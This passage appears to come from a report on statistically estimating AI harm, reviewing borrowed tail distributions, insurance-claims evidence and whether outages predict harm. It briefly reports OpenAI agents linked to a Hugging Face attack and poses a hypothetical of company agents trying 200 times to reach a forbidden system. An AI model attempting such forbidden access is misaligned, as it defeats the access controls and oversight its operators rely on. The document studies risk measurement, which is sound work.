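They found the predictions reliable at several levels of harmfulness. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas a deployment may be thousands of times larger than its test. If the split ignored which request each paraphrase came from, as the description suggests, there is also a 96% chance that all 309 requests appeared in the evaluation set. The test therefore supports using the method for familiar queries, but not for new kinds of use.

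### Borrowing a tail from another field

When an AI system has no loss history, an analyst can start from a process that does. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes taking the distribution of a similar process without AI and adding a small probability of extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_similar(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

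The extreme part might be a generalised Pareto distribution, as for long outages. Perrier demonstrates the idea on an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. He compares the business with and without AI, mostly with ε at about 2%, and links the three stages in two ways.

| Simulation | Mean without AI | Mean with full AI | Average of worst 5% without AI | Average of worst 5% with full AI |
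|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages linked by correlations | 13.0 | 11.8 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Stages move between working and failed states | 39.6 | 43.9 | 129.8 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean outcome while making the tail heavier. But the mean rises in the second simulation. Perrier also built the heavier tail into the model, so it isn't a finding about AI.

One of the assumed tails also isn't extreme. Ordinary errors by the AI demand forecaster have a standard deviation of 10, so about a third of them are larger than 10 in either direction. The "extreme" errors average 3.7, and only about 5% of them exceed 10. The part of the model meant to represent rare disasters therefore mostly produces smaller errors than the part representing ordinary ones. Comparing the model with real data would have revealed this quickly.

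Borrowing a tail exponent from another field is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. If 2% of failures exceed a severity threshold, and severity above it follows a power law with tail exponent α, then the share of all failures that exceed 100 times the threshold is 0.02 × 100^(−α). That is 1 in 5,000 if α is 1 and 1 in 500,000 if α is 2. An analyst who borrows α from data breaches, for example, should repeat the estimate with values from at least one other field.

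Perrier also recommends updating the borrowed distribution as AI data arrive. This will quickly improve the estimate of the ordinary part, but not that of the tail. Rejecting an ε of 2% takes about 150 failures with no extreme one among them, and rejecting 0.2% takes about 1,500. Estimating the tail's shape requires dozens of extreme failures, and an analyst who has that many no longer needs a borrowed distribution.

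### What insurers know about losses

Insurance claims record money paid, so they are better for estimating rare, large losses than ratings or counts of news reports. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use, while the largest losses are growing.

The first half of the argument uses two indices, one of incidents and one of usage. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index doubled each year and the usage index grew about 4.5-fold each year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to (2/4.5)², or about 20% of its initial value. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and that the indices combine very different things. Even if the indices are taken at face value, the total number of incidents quadrupled. If the average loss per incident also grew more than fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use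 rose.

The evidence for larger losses is a series of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honor. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, and blamed them for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that recent lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

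This sequence doesn't yet show that the tail has changed. Four times as many incidents would produce larger record losses even if the distribution stayed the same, about four times as large if α is 1. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is far greater than that, but the refund case became famous for its novelty and may not have been the largest loss of its year. The later figures are claims or forecasts, not payments. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, which benefits from demand for cover. The argument is plausible because customers now give AI systems more consequential work, but supporting it would require a list of paid losses with dates and a consistent rule for inclusion.

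Insurers could supply such a list. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of claims, public incidents and near misses. To fit a tail, an analyst would have to account for each policy's terms, because losses below the deductible never appear (truncation) and a loss above the policy's limit may appear only as the limit (censoring). The formula for incidents still open at collection therefore works here too, with the limit in place of the time elapsed so far.

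Past claims will go out of date quickly, since the tasks that AI agents can complete are changing within months. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to set prices partly by testing each customer's system, which again raises the problem of converting a test rate into a deployment rate. Customers also share suppliers. Three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause thousands of claims at once. When estimating the tail, those claims count as a single event whose size is their sum.

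### Whether outages reveal anything about harm

Outages and severe harm have different causes and different limits. This is the main objection to estimating how often severe harm occurs from the tail of the outage severity distribution, even though outages are common and severe harm is rare. An outage becomes more severe every minute until engineers repair the service, and the user-minutes lost can't exceed the number of users multiplied by the outage's length. A harmful answer can do its damage in seconds, and how much damage an agent does depends on which systems it can enter and who relies on them, neither of which can be estimated from outage repair times.

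Of everything in a harm record, the time a failure goes undetected is most like an outage's duration, so it is what the distribution of long outages is most likely to fit. For OpenAI's incidents in 2026, the power law fitted above 3 hours implies that about one in 200 lasts more than nine days. Anthropic took weeks to begin investigating the faults in Claude's answers in 2025, and its earliest break-in of 2026 went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. These are selected cases, so they can't show what share of harmful failures stay hidden that long, but they make it unlikely that undetected harm and outages last for similar lengths of time.

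The best reply is to abandon the tail index and claim only that a company that often breaks its service may also be more likely to release a harmful model or miss a warning, because both kinds of failure involve the same engineers, release process and monitoring. In one example of a shared cause, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the share of misrouted requests. In another, the activity of OpenAI's agents caused an internal outage two weeks before the company linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes a similar point about near misses, arguing that less severe incidents may precede serious ones.

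However, shared causes don't imply a fixed ratio of minor to severe events. Trout and colleagues describe how American anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers responded to rising premiums in the 1970s by starting a project to study claims. Deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, while patient mortality fell tenfold. Multiplying the number of claims in the 1990s by the 1970s share would have overestimated claims for death or permanent brain damage by 75%. If Trout and colleagues are right about AI, severe failures are now becoming a larger share of incidents, and the same method would underestimate them.

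Near misses are more informative when each one tests a specific barrier. Suppose a company's agents tried 200 times in a year to reach a forbidden system, and the access controls stopped every attempt. By the rule of three, the controls could still fail in up to 1.5% of attempts, or about three of the next 200. This bound is high because there were only 200 attempts, but it is based on the harm in question, unlike a ratio borrowed from outages. It holds only if attempts are independent, and they would not be if one wrong setting disabled the controls for a week and let every attempt through.

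A company could use its own records to test whether outages and harmful outputs share causes. It would compare how often harmful or wrong outputs came from software releases that caused an outage and from releases that didn't. The comparison has to include minor failures, because severe ones are too rare. If the rates were 10% and 5%, the company would need about 435 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate was clearly higher for releases that caused outages, the company would have good reason to use the outage log to decide which teams or releases need closer checks for harm. To estimate how often severe harm occurs, it would still need data on losses, measured in dollars, injuries or exposed records.
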